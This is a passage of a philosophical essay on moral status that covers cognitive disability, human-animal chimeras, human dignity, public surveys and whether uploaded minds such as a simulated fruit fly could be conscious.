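The main objection to basing status on capacities is that some humans may lack the relevant ones. The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts we have reason to believe that anyone lacks them. McMahan thinks some people very probably do, because brain development is gradual and can stop at any stage. If he is right, this view implies that a self-aware monkey would have higher status than some human beings.

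McMahan illustrates the conflict with organ transplants. Most people would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human. Almost nobody would accept killing a human whose cognitive disabilities left them with the same capacities as the chimpanzee, or lower ones, even to save several people. McMahan says nobody has yet reconciled these judgements. He would bring them closer mainly by improving the treatment of animals. But people with such disabilities would still lose some of their protection unless animals received all the protection that humans have now.

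Kagan replies that a being's status can depend on what it could have been. He calls someone a "modal person" if they are not a person and cannot become one, but could have been one. Someone whose brain stopped developing after an accident in infancy could have been a person, and Kagan thinks this gives them a higher status than an animal with similar abilities. He writes in *What's Wrong with Speciesism* that he is not confident that this view can be adequately defended.

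DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, compares the proposal to giving a football team points for a field goal that its kicker missed but could easily have scored. The team may bitterly regret the miss, but it gets no points. DeGrazia also imagines two infants born without cerebral hemispheres, one because of an accident in the womb and the other because of its genes. If genes are essential to identity, only the first could have been a person, so only the first would have the higher status, which is hard to believe. Kagan can avoid this result because he also holds that such possibilities raise a being's status only if its actual capacities already give it some. The football analogy is harder to answer, since he still has to explain why a missed possibility should count at all.

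McMahan adds that Kagan's definition leaves out beings that can still become persons, so an infant born without most of its brain would have higher status than a healthy newborn. Kagan could include potential persons, but once gene therapy could turn dogs into persons, ordinary dogs would qualify as well, and humans would no longer be special.

Some philosophers base status on capacities that more humans share, such as caring about things or giving and receiving love. This protects many more people, though not everyone, and may also raise the status of some ordinary animals. Others keep the demanding capacities and look for secondary grounds for giving people who lack them full status, or at least the same treatment.

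One such ground is trusteeship. T. M. Scanlon suggests that a trustee could object to principles on a disabled person's behalf, by asking what that person could reasonably reject if they understood the question. It is unclear why a trustee could not do the same for a chimpanzee. Another ground is family. Parents have a duty to treat their disabled child as an equal, and everyone else must respect that duty. But this ground would give very little protection to a child whose relatives had died or abandoned them.

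The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on disability proposes a strong presumption that every human has full moral status, because people tend to underestimate those with cognitive disabilities and mistakes can be terrible for the victims. Treating someone as able to communicate may also help them learn to. The entry admits that this defence may seem grudging, since a sufficiently accurate test could in theory remove the protection. It is still the most convincing of the three as a practical rule. Part of the reasoning would also apply to an enhanced monkey, because tests designed for ordinary monkeys might easily miss its abilities.

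### Whether any threshold can avoid being arbitrary

Even if everyone agreed on the right capacities, they would still need to decide how much of them a being must have. Arnason tries to avoid this problem by treating self-consciousness as something a being either has or lacks. It could be like freezing, since water is either frozen or not even though its temperature varies by degrees. In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Floris and Timmer reply that the laws of nature explain why water freezes at a particular point, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why a particular amount of memory, foresight and reasoning should make a being a person. They concede that a simple property such as consciousness might appear only when the right parts come together, but they doubt that this is true of autonomy.

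Kagan's hierarchy seems to need no threshold, because any degree of autonomy counts. But if rights keep getting stronger as autonomy increases, people have unequal rights, as they would on any purely graded scale. If they don't, a creature that makes one simple choice every ten years, such as deciding to have lunch, has the same status as everyone else. Kagan ends up defending a limited number of levels on practical grounds, which again requires thresholds.

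Floris and Timmer argue that crossing a threshold of mental capacity can make only a moderate difference to a being's status. They imagine a scale of capacity on which a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10, with the threshold for persons at 5. McMahan has described the gap between those who command respect and those who do not as "not so much a line as a chasm". On such a view, the child might have a status of 10 and the dolphin only 4. Floris and Timmer object that nobody can say why the threshold is at 5 and not at 4 or 6, so the child's interests should not count for much more than the dolphin's. If adults and children are equals, an adult's interests should not count for much more than the dolphin's either.

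This would make it much harder to justify experiments on partly enhanced monkeys. On Arnason's account, researchers could improve a monkey's mind almost to the point of self-consciousness without changing its status. If Floris and Timmer are right, the interests of a monkey just below that point would count nearly as much as those of a person just above it.

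## The views that species, human dignity or relationships decide

Ranking beings by mental capacity could place a self-aware monkey above some human beings. Many people conclude that something else must matter too, such as being human, having human dignity, or sharing a life with others. These ideas are closer to everyday moral thinking than theories based on sentience or self-awareness. But people developed them by thinking about beings that were plainly human or plainly animal, so their implications for an upload or a chimera aren't obvious.

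### Loyalty to human beings

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). According to Clarke and Savulescu in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), he distinguished this preference from racism because he thought "it's a human being" gives a reason for favouring someone. A person who justifies favouring a man by saying "he's white" has no reply when asked what that has to do with it. Williams also argued that people can judge importance only from a human point of view, because the universe has no point of view from which anything matters. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens deciding that the world would be better without humans, and thought the right question for any humans who agreed would be which side they were on.

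Clarke and Savulescu reply that "it's a human being" sounds like a reason to us because we are human, just as "he's white" sounds like a reason to white supremacists. The example of the aliens is harder to dismiss, since people can stand by their own kind in danger without despising anyone else. But this loyalty doesn't determine anyone's moral status, any more than parents' loyalty to their own child does. Humans might have a reason to side with humans even if some chimeras or uploads had full moral status.

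### A rational nature

Eberl and Ballard (2009), in *Metaphysical and Ethical Perspectives on Creating Animal-Human Chimeras*, base a being's moral status on what kind of being it is. Following Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who built on Aristotle, they hold that every being with a rational nature has the status of a person, even if it cannot reason yet. Its species makes no difference, so an ape or a dolphin would qualify if it turned out to be rational.

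They explain this with the example of speaking Spanish. A Spanish speaker keeps the ability while silent, whereas someone who has never studied Spanish lacks the ability but can develop it. Similarly, a human embryo can't yet think rationally but can develop that ability, because in a supportive environment it will grow the necessary brain by itself. A sperm cell can't do this, because something outside it must first turn it into a different kind of thing. On this account, embryos, newborns and sleeping adults all have the same status.

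Chimeras raise the question of when added cells change a being's nature. Eberl and Ballard distinguish changes that a thing survives, such as a woman's hair changing colour, from changes that replace it with something else, such as a desk burning to ashes. A mouse with a human immune system is still a mouse. If human cells gave a monkey embryo the capacity to develop self-conscious rational thought, the result would be a new kind of being with a person's status. It seems that nobody would then have enhanced the monkey, since the original monkey would no longer exist.

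Eberl and Ballard accept that the account distinguishes between the two infants in DeGrazia's objection to Kagan, since the one harmed in the womb has a rational nature and the one with the genetic defect may not. This distinction is no easier to believe here than in Kagan's view.

In *The Uniquely Human and the Question of Chimeras* (Church Life Journal), Dillon Stull gives the Aristotelian view a different emphasis. Stull argues that an animal thinks and feels with its whole body, so a human brain part in an animal would not bring a human mind with it. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which scientists put rat stem cells into a mouse embryo that could not grow a gallbladder. The rat cells built a mouse-sized one, although rats have no gallbladder. Stull also suggests that only the human body, or something very like it, may be able to support a mind like ours, because no other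 species has one. This last step is weak, because such a mind evolving only once is little evidence about which other bodies could support it.

### Human dignity

In 2004 Philip Karpowicz, Cynthia Cohen and Derek van der Kooy defended putting human stem cells into animal embryos, but they opposed giving research animals human mental capacities because they thought it would undermine human dignity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection is to giving such capacities to an individual "trapped" in an animal's body.

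A pig might be able to reason, reflect on its choices and want a conversation, yet have trotters, be unable to speak and know nobody like itself. If its keepers were kind, Streiffer's worry that people will fail to respect its new status would not apply, but the pig would still have abilities it could hardly use. Someone who accepts the dignity argument can therefore object to making the pig, however well people treat it afterwards.

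Devolder, Yip and Douglas (2019), in *The Ethics of Creating and Using Human-Animal Chimeras*, respond that creating a chimera is not an affront to human dignity, whether or not the chimera has such dignity. If it lacks human dignity, making it is no more an affront than breeding ants. If it has human dignity, making it is like having a child, which nobody considers an affront. They add that where a chimera's dignity is uncertain, researchers could do to it only what they could permissibly do to a human child.

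Making the pig seems different from having a child, because parents don't normally expect their child's body to keep it from using its mind. But if that is the objection, the pig's frustration and loneliness explain it, and anyone who cares about suffering can raise it without mentioning dignity. Dignity would add something only if making the pig were wrong even when the pig was content, and it is hard to say who would then be wronged.

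Calling this dignity human is also a problem. Karpowicz and his colleagues wrote that the relevant capacities seem to belong only to human beings. Graham (2023), in *Of Mice-Rats and Pig-Men*, objects that many animals show rationality, emotional complexity or social relationships. Perhaps only humans have the full combination, but if dignity required it, the humans who lack it would have no dignity. Palacios-González (2015), in *Human dignity and the creation of human–nonhuman chimeras*, argues that dignity arguments often confuse making a chimera with what a laboratory might do to it later.

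### A shared life

Cora Diamond's essay "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978) begins with the fact that people do not eat their dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be perfectly good. Theories of interests struggle to explain this, because the dead person cannot suffer from it. Diamond thinks that refusing to eat people, like naming babies and holding funerals, is part of what gives us our idea of a human being. We don't first notice that humans have certain capacities and then work out how to treat them. People who name a dog and let it into the house don't regard it as food either, and Diamond thinks we can come to see other animals as fellow creatures too.

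Alice Crary makes a related case against "moral individualism", the assumption that only a being's own characteristics determine how others should treat it. She holds that being human matters in itself, so we owe people with severe cognitive disabilities the same respect as anyone else. Graham takes a similar approach to chimeras and argues that how we should treat them depends on context rather than on their moral status.

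Customs can be bad, as the settled customs for dealing with slaves were. Graham answers that most people can recognise some acts as wrong without consulting a theory. That is true, but two people who look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether what happens there is wrong will have little to appeal to.

### An upload and a pig

Suppose that Rosa dies after her brain is scanned, and that her upload wakes up and asks for her husband. Suppose also that the upload is conscious, which some philosophers think is impossible.

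Relational views give the clearest answer in this case. If Rosa's husband and friends accept the upload as Rosa, they will feel bound by old promises and affections, and a relational view can treat those ties as creating real duties. It gives much less support for duties to a second copy that the husband never meets, or to the upload of someone whose family is dead. Where nobody has shared a life with uploads, Diamond's approach gives no answer yet.

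A species-based view settles whether an upload has full moral status only if it makes being human a requirement. The upload then lacks full status, because software belongs to no species. The requirement would exclude every artificial mind, however sophisticated, which Clarke and Savulescu take as a reason to reject it. If being human is only one way of having full status, the upload may still have it on other grounds.

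Eberl and Ballard do not discuss uploads, and their account could support either answer about whether an upload is a person. Aquinas believed that angels are rational beings without bodies, so a person need not be an animal. But Eberl and Ballard base a human person's status on being alive as well as sentient and rational, and software is not alive. On Stull's view, an upload with no body would have no mind, though Stull allows that synthetic systems that can both feel and move might have one. If dignity depends on mental capacities, Rosa's upload has it, and leaving the upload with no way to speak or act would be a worse case of trapping than the pig's.

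A pig whose cortex has grown mostly from human cells would be a larger version of the mice with human tissue in place of a cortex. Eberl and Ballard would ask whether the pig has the inner capacity to develop self-conscious rational thought. If not, it has an animal's status, however many of its cells are human. They give the example of a hydatidiform mole, a mass of placental tissue that is genetically like a human embryo but can never grow a working brain. The test is clear in principle, but nobody can apply it, or the dignity argument, without knowing how the human cells affect the pig's mind.

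On a relational view, we need to know less about the pig's mind, but two identical pigs may have different moral claims if one grows up in a family and the other in a laboratory. People already treat pets and farm animals differently in this way, which is what critics of farming object to.

In *Reframing the Ethical Issues in Part-Human Animal Research*, Haber and Benham offer a compromise to people who want species to count. Descent from humans would be enough for full moral consideration. Any other link to humanity would count only alongside morally relevant features, such as the capacity to suffer or to make choices. Neither the pig nor Rosa's upload descends from humans in the ordinary way, so their moral status would depend on what their minds are like.

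### The moral confusion argument

These unclear answers are the basis of an objection to making chimeras. Robert and Baylis (2003), in *Crossing Species Boundaries*, argue that species have no fixed boundaries in nature. Biologists use between nine and twenty-two definitions of a species, and no known stretch of DNA is common to all humans. Yet people make everyday moral decisions as if the boundaries were fixed.

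People assign moral status to humans and animals in different ways. A human has it whatever the reason for their birth, even if the parents wanted a tissue donor for another child. An animal's status depends largely on what humans want it for, so a rabbit can be a pet, a meal or a research subject. A part-human animal fits neither way of assigning status. Robert and Baylis suggest that such creatures would cause "inexorable moral confusion" and threaten the many institutions that depend on separating humans from animals.

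Robert and Baylis consider the reply that people are already confused about the moral status of embryos and patients in a vegetative state. They answer that many people would still find part-human creatures threatening enough to justify a ban. But they do not endorse a ban, and ask whether protecting one's own privileged place is a good reason for anything. In *Revisiting Inexorable Moral Confusion About the Moral Status of Human–Nonhuman Chimeras* (2021), they set out to specify the idea they had earlier only sketched, in light of newer science and ethics.

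Haber and Benham trace the confusion to a mistaken belief that human cells carry a human essence wherever they go. If they did, a mouse with human neurons would have two essences, each calling for different treatment. But cells adjust to their surroundings, as the rat cells that built a gallbladder did, and no feature of development is known to belong to all humans and only humans. People may still be uncertain about what a chimera can feel or think, but evidence can reduce that uncertainty. They think this uncertainty gives critics a better objection, because researchers can assess a chimera's status only after making it, when they may already have done wrong.

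This reply shows that the confusion would rest on a mistake, but people could still make it. Robert and Baylis had already said that the belief in fixed species is false but widespread. Surveys could test whether chimeras really would confuse people.

### What the public thinks

Crane, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *The American Public Is Ready to Accept Human-Animal Chimera Research*, surveyed 430 Americans about growing human organs in pigs. Of these, 59% accepted every step of the process, and 82% accepted at least the first step, injecting human stem cells into pig embryos. People were least comfortable with human cells in an animal's brain, sperm or eggs, according to CiRA, the Kyoto institute where some of the researchers work. Attitudes may differ between countries. Kantor (2017), in *Public Support in the U.S. for Human‐Animal Chimera Research*, cites a Japanese survey in which 49%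 opposed such research.

People can accept research and still be unsure what they owe the animals it produces. Devolder, Rottman and colleagues (2025) tested the confusion argument in *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?* They told 330 Americans about rats implanted with human brain tissue that was not expected to change the rats' mental abilities. About 85% thought that animals with such tissue should have the same moral rights as normal ones, and 79% thought harming them was equally wrong. Asked how human a chimpanzee with human brain tissue would be, 73% answered 0%.

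A separate study of 182 people in Britain, by Devolder and colleagues, left open whether human brain cells had changed a pig's mind. On a scale where 4 meant "exactly the same" moral value as a normal pig, participants gave the pig with human brain cells an average of 4.66. They seem to have ranked it slightly higher among animals, and there was no sign that they questioned whether it was an animal.

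The American respondents were also less willing to eat bacon from a pig with human brain tissue (an average of 4.27 on a seven-point scale) than ordinary bacon (5.46). Devolder and colleagues suspect that this reflects a general dislike of unnatural food. Diamond's account offers another explanation, since people may feel that something is not for eating without thinking that it has more rights.

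A newer survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes About Human Brain Organoids* (Cate, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026), found more unease among a representative sample of 2,030 American adults questioned in September 2025. About 59% supported research with brain organoids, but 43% agreed that using organoids would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 40% agreed that it would make it too difficult to say what is human. The questions may explain much of the difference between the surveys. Cate and colleagues asked about the future of the technology, after a description that mentioned both transplants into animals and links to computers, whereas Devolder and colleagues asked their American respondents about animals whose abilities would stay the same. People may have no trouble classifying a particular animal even if they worry about where the technology is heading.

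The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found in 2018 that people more sensitive to sexual disgust condemned mind uploading more, while science fiction fans approved of it more. These findings are about approval of the procedure and don't show how people would treat the uploaded mind.

These results count against the prediction that today's chimeras will cause widespread moral confusion. However, the respondents were imagining animals they had never met, and Devolder and colleagues accept that more radical mixtures might still cause such confusion. A majority also cannot settle what a chimera's moral status is. Clarke and Savulescu point out that most people in slave-owning societies would have wrongly denied that all humans have equal status.

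## Whether an uploaded mind could be conscious

So far, we have assumed that Rosa's upload is conscious, meaning that it has experiences, such as seeing red or feeling cold. If it is not conscious, nothing can feel good or bad to it, and on the sentience view nobody can wrong it, however much it sounds like Rosa. There are two reasons to doubt that it is conscious. Software may never reproduce a brain's workings closely enough, and even a perfect reproduction might have no experiences.

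### How emulation would work

Most plans for emulation start with a dead brain. Researchers would preserve it, cut it into thin slices, photograph each slice under an electron microscope, and trace the neurons from one slice to the next to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. They would then write an equation for each neuron, describing how it responds to signals from other neurons. A program that runs these equations would be linked to a simulated body, which would send it sensory signals and move in response to its commands.

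Getting the equations right is the hard part. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how quickly each one recovers after firing. To find that out, scientists have to record living neurons and adjust the equations until the digital neurons behave the same way. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, nobody has recorded the firing of every neuron in any adult animal's brain. The most anyone has recorded is about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, for a few minutes.

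Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120th of natural speed and covered about five minutes of brain time. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation wasn't a copy of anyone's brain. Schons thinks a true emulation would also need to include hormones, some cells other than neurons, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these.

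### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalism is the view that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. If it is true, an accurate enough emulation of Rosa's brain would be conscious. Chalmers (1995) defends a version of this view in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He argues that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences. A system's organisation, in his sense, consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs.

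His main argument imagines turning a man's brain into silicon:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of the man's brain has exactly the same organisation as the original, but no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn the brain into that copy gradually, replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. The organisation would never change, so the man would behave normally throughout.
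3. Somewhere along the way, his experiences must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If they vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. If they faded, the man would at some stage be conscious and perfectly rational, but wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so the silicon copy is probably conscious after all.

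Chalmers illustrates the fifth step with Joe, whose brain is half silicon. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. He reasons well and sincerely believes what he says. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that someone's experiences could differ so much from what he believes they are.

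Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. Another objection is that the argument resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn the heap into something else. But that puzzle depends on ignoring borderline cases, whereas Chalmers allows for them and objects to what one would be like.

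The argument from fading experiences does not rule out a copy that sees blue where the man sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers imagines installing a silicon circuit beside part of the man's brain, with a switch that passes control between them. If the silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch would make an apple look blue to him instead of red, and flipping it back would make it look red again. Yet he would notice no change, even while paying full attention, because his brain's organisation would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

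An upload on an ordinary computer differs from a brain with a chip for every neuron because a limited number of processors take turns working out what all the neurons do. Chalmers tries to cover this case too by imagining that tiny people who follow rules replace the neurons, then take over one another's jobs until a single worker does everything from written records. He thinks the whole system would still be conscious if the pattern of causes and effects survived in the records, although the worker would not share its experiences.

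He argues only that the conclusion is plausible and accepts that he has not proved it. Someone who believes that experiences could fade unnoticed can reject it without contradiction.

### What the critics reject

John Searle argued that being organised like a brain could not be enough to make something conscious, because water pipes could in principle be organised that way and would obviously not be conscious. Chalmers answers that it seems just as strange for a mass of neurons to be conscious, and yet it is.

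Searle also suggested what the replacement might feel like. As the chips took over, the patient would realise that they were going blind and try to say so, but would hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. They would know that their experience was fading. Searle therefore rejected the assumption that someone whose brain keeps its organisation also keeps the same beliefs.

Chalmers replies that the patient's horror could not occur anywhere in the brain. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle can hardly say that the chips are producing the new thoughts. This seems right, unless beliefs can change without any change in what the brain is doing.

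The philosopher Ned Block makes a simpler objection, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth takes up in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). If consciousness depends on the brain's material, replacing that material will change the patient's experiences, and the patient may not notice. Block thus accepts that a rational person could be this wrong about their own experience. People do miss surprisingly large changes in what they see, but usually because they are attending to something else. Those cases only weakly support the idea that someone could stare at an apple and miss its change from red to blue.

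Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His main objection to the replacement argument is that a chip probably could not do exactly what a neuron does. For example, neurons signal partly with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so the replacements would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which ties their signals to their metabolism. If the chips worked differently, the patient's behaviour would change too, so there would be no puzzle about how consciousness could disappear while everything else stayed the same.

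Chalmers had already answered that his principle applies only to systems with the same organisation, so a chip that cannot match a neuron is no counterexample. This reply defends the principle but does not show that uploads could be conscious. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness needs. In that case, functionalism could be true even though every upload would be unconscious.

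A defender of uploading might reply that software can simulate the nitric oxide too. Seth doubts that this would be enough, because simulating something usually doesn't produce it. For example, simulating rain doesn't make anything wet. But some simulations do produce what they simulate, as when a program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers. The disagreement is partly about whether consciousness is more like addition or rain in this respect, and the replacement argument is one of the few attempts to decide this without assuming an answer.

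Seth also gives a positive reason for linking consciousness to life. He thinks the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, including those from inside the body, and that perceptions are its best guesses. Predictions about the body help regulate things like blood pressure and keep the animal alive, and Seth thinks emotions and moods come from them. This regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. Unlike a computer, a living brain maintains itself in this way, so it may be impossible to separate the process from the material.

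Seth's account is a reasonable explanation of why human experience is so concerned with the body, but it is less clear that it rules out conscious uploads. An emulation could regulate a simulated body, and anyone who thinks that isn't enough would have to explain why only real metabolism counts. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* makes the related criticism that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Seth does not claim to have shown that conscious machines are impossible, and he allows that some might be alive in the relevant sense without being made of carbon.

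Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, counts against consciousness in most uploads for a different reason. Seth notes that, on this theory, consciousness depends on a system's causal structure and not on its functional organisation. Roughly, it depends on how much the system's physical parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Neurons in a brain act on one another directly and in loops. Two simulated neurons may be closely connected in a program, but in an ordinary computer they are physically just memory that a processor reads and updates in turn.

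Supporters of the theory judge whether a system is conscious by its hardware, so they would give much the same verdict on a computer running Rosa's emulation as on the same computer running a spreadsheet, and deny that it has a mind like hers. On their view, the same emulation might be conscious if it ran on chips with physical connections like those between neurons. So they can accept that some silicon brains are conscious, but must reject Chalmers's extension of the argument to a single worker who does every neuron's job. They must also accept that an emulation could have all of Rosa's reasons for saying it was conscious and still be wrong.

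### From consciousness to equal standing

In "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza gave a general argument for thinking that a conscious upload would matter as much as the person it came from. Their first premise is that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. Their second is that there could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any relevant way. Such beings would therefore deserve the same consideration as humans.

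The argument depends on which properties count as relevant, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think only psychological and social ones do. On their view, if Rosa's upload has her memories, hopes and fears, and can love her husband as she did, neither its silicon nor its origin in a laboratory is a reason to treat it as less important. Someone who thinks being human matters in itself will disagree, for the reasons Williams and Crary gave.

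Seth could accept both premises and still deny that uploads have equal status, since a lack of consciousness would be a relevant difference. Searle could do the same, because he thought an artificial machine might be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain. The argument therefore doesn't show that any upload is conscious, and it supports full moral status only for uploads whose minds are enough like a person's. By the same reasoning, a conscious upload of a mouse would have the status of a mouse. The argument also doesn't settle what people would owe an upload in practice, because uploads can be paused and copied.

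### The fruit fly

The fruit fly is the closest thing to a real test case. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model that year.

Every neuron in Shiu's model follows the same rule with the same settings. It adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses charge, and fires if the charge reaches a threshold. For example, if the threshold were 10, two signals of 6 arriving together would make the neuron fire. If the first had faded to 2 before the second arrived, the total would be only 8 and the neuron would not fire. The neurons differ in their connections. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and an estimate of which chemical the first neuron releases determines whether it excites or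 inhibits the second.

When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in this simple model, activity spread along the feeding pathways, and according to Schons the firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This is good evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about what a brain does. But the model cannot learn, and it has no states of hunger or fullness.

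In March 2026 Eon Systems joined this model to a virtual fly body with 87 joints. The program updates the brain and the body in turn, in 15-millisecond steps. When virtual dust collects on the fly's antennae, for example, the program activates touch neurons in the brain model. If the activity spreads to certain neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, the fly grooms itself. A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons, but the demonstration relies on a handful. Eon's team manually set how strongly some of them affect the body. The team also added a separate model of the fly's visual system, but describes its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

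The company's chief executive, Andregg, made much larger claims in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), calling the result a real uploaded animal and reporting "91% behavior accuracy". He added that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility that it has experiences seriously and is working to give it a rich environment. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he said that he and his collaborators think the fly "is conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. Gizmodo reports that Eon expects a perfect simulation of a human brain to be conscious.

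Even a functionalist has little reason to accept Andregg's later statement about the virtual fly. Chalmers's principle covers systems with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain, and this model leaves out learning, hormones and most of the differences between neurons. It is also uncertain whether living flies are conscious. The virtual fly's response to sugar doesn't show that it tastes anything, since a smoke alarm responds to smoke without smelling it. Andregg's first announcement was more cautious about the fly's experience, and that caution seems better justified.

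Most of the criticism concerned the earlier claim that this was an upload. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) objects that the body model can hide the brain model's failures. The body already has routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model only has to trigger them. Carboncopies, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that even random signals could then produce what looks like a fly's behaviour. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* says the demonstration leaves out the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a living fly. It adds that a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) could replace the whole connectome and produce much the same video.

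Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long campaigned for preserving brains so that people can upload them later, called the video misleading. He said that researchers still lack a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that a true fly upload is probably years or decades away. The fly researcher Alexander Bates told The Verge that Eon had still not explained the 91% figure. Aran Nayebi, who works on machine learning, complained that the model left out neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. That is slightly unfair, because the model includes rough estimates of both, though nobody has measured either across the whole brain.

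Andregg stood by the claim and said there are different levels of uploading. Preserving Hope replies that Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as would any brain model that uses real wiring. It seems better to call the demonstration a research platform, as Eon does in its own technical account. Eon is much more careful there than in the announcement, and says the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

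A later experiment showed that lifelike movement can reveal very little. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's brain to a virtual fly body. They randomly assigned signals from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's six legs, rewarding it for imitating real flies. The fly walked very realistically, although the worm has no legs and only 302 neurons.

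Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can behave like an animal without working like one. They suspect that a random network would have done as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the trained network. But they did not test this, and one reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring might have helped, since worms also move rhythmically. Another reviewer noted that Eon had published too little for anyone to refute its work directly. Eon's fly also differs from the sphinx, because its makers set the links between brain and body by hand instead of training them. Still, a single case is enough to show that realistic walking is poor evidence of a faithful brain model. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled only by a trained network.

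### What could settle the matter

Researchers could better test whether an emulation is faithful by examining its internal activity. Flies have a group of neurons that acts as a compass, tracking which way the animal is facing. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests checking whether a digital fly's compass works like a living fly's, and comparing the two brains both when the fly is idle and when it is active. A memory test would be even stricter, because a model of a typical fly would fail it. Researchers could teach a fly to avoid a smell, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation avoids the smell without further training.

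Scientists can also investigate how much detail a faithful copy needs. Seth describes ways to measure whether knowing a system's finer details improves predictions of its large-scale activity. If knowing the chemistry inside neurons barely improved those predictions, his doubts about silicon would be much weaker. If it improved them a lot, an emulation built from simple digital neurons would probably fail even if functionalism is true.

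Neither what an emulation said nor the activity inside it would show that it was conscious. A perfect emulation of a person's brain would describe the smell of coffee, say that it was conscious and beg people not to delete it. Functionalists would expect this because they think the emulation would be conscious. Their opponents would expect the same words because the program would copy whatever in the person's brain made them talk that way. Both sides would also expect the activity inside the program to match the activity in the brain, so a match would not show which side was right.

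Chalmers admits that carrying out his own thought experiment would not prove his view. If surgeons really installed the switch in his head, he would report that the apple stayed red, and he would become more convinced that he was right. The experiment could still test Seth's claim that silicon cannot do a neuron's job. If patients began to speak or act differently however good the chips were, that would support the claim. If nothing changed, the claim would be much weaker, but Block and the supporters of integrated information theory could hold their positions as before.

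The best hope of finding out whether an upload is conscious is probably a theory of consciousness that is trusted because it correctly predicts what humans experience, such as when an anaesthetic will take effect or which brain damage will remove colour from someone's vision. Scientists could then apply the theory to uploads. But every human who helped to test it would have both a brain's organisation and a brain's biology, so the theory might predict human experience very well without showing which of the two matters. An upload would have the organisation without the biology, but it would give the same testimony whichever one mattered.

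## Whether human genes and neurons give animals new mental capacities

Altered animals are easier to study than uploads because researchers have already made some of them and can test what they do. The results matter most to people who think higher capacities raise moral status, but even on the sentience view a new capacity can change what an animal needs. A good test score is not enough to show a new capacity, because the animal may just be better at something its species already does, as when a mouse learns a maze unusually fast. Thinking about its own past and future would be a new capacity for a mouse, as far as anyone knows.

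Few researchers have looked for new mental capacities in animals given human genes or neurons. A National Academies document cites a 2019 review of 150 studies in which scientists put human cells into animals. In most of these studies, the cell structure of the host's brain seems not to have changed, and few tested the animals' behaviour.

### Human glia in mice

Some of the best evidence that human cells can improve an animal's learning comes from glia, the brain cells that support neurons. In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2013) injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia. The mice had weakened immune systems, so they did not reject the cells. By adulthood, human glia had spread widely through their brains. Many of these were astrocytes, which help regulate the connections between neurons and are much larger in humans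 than in mice.

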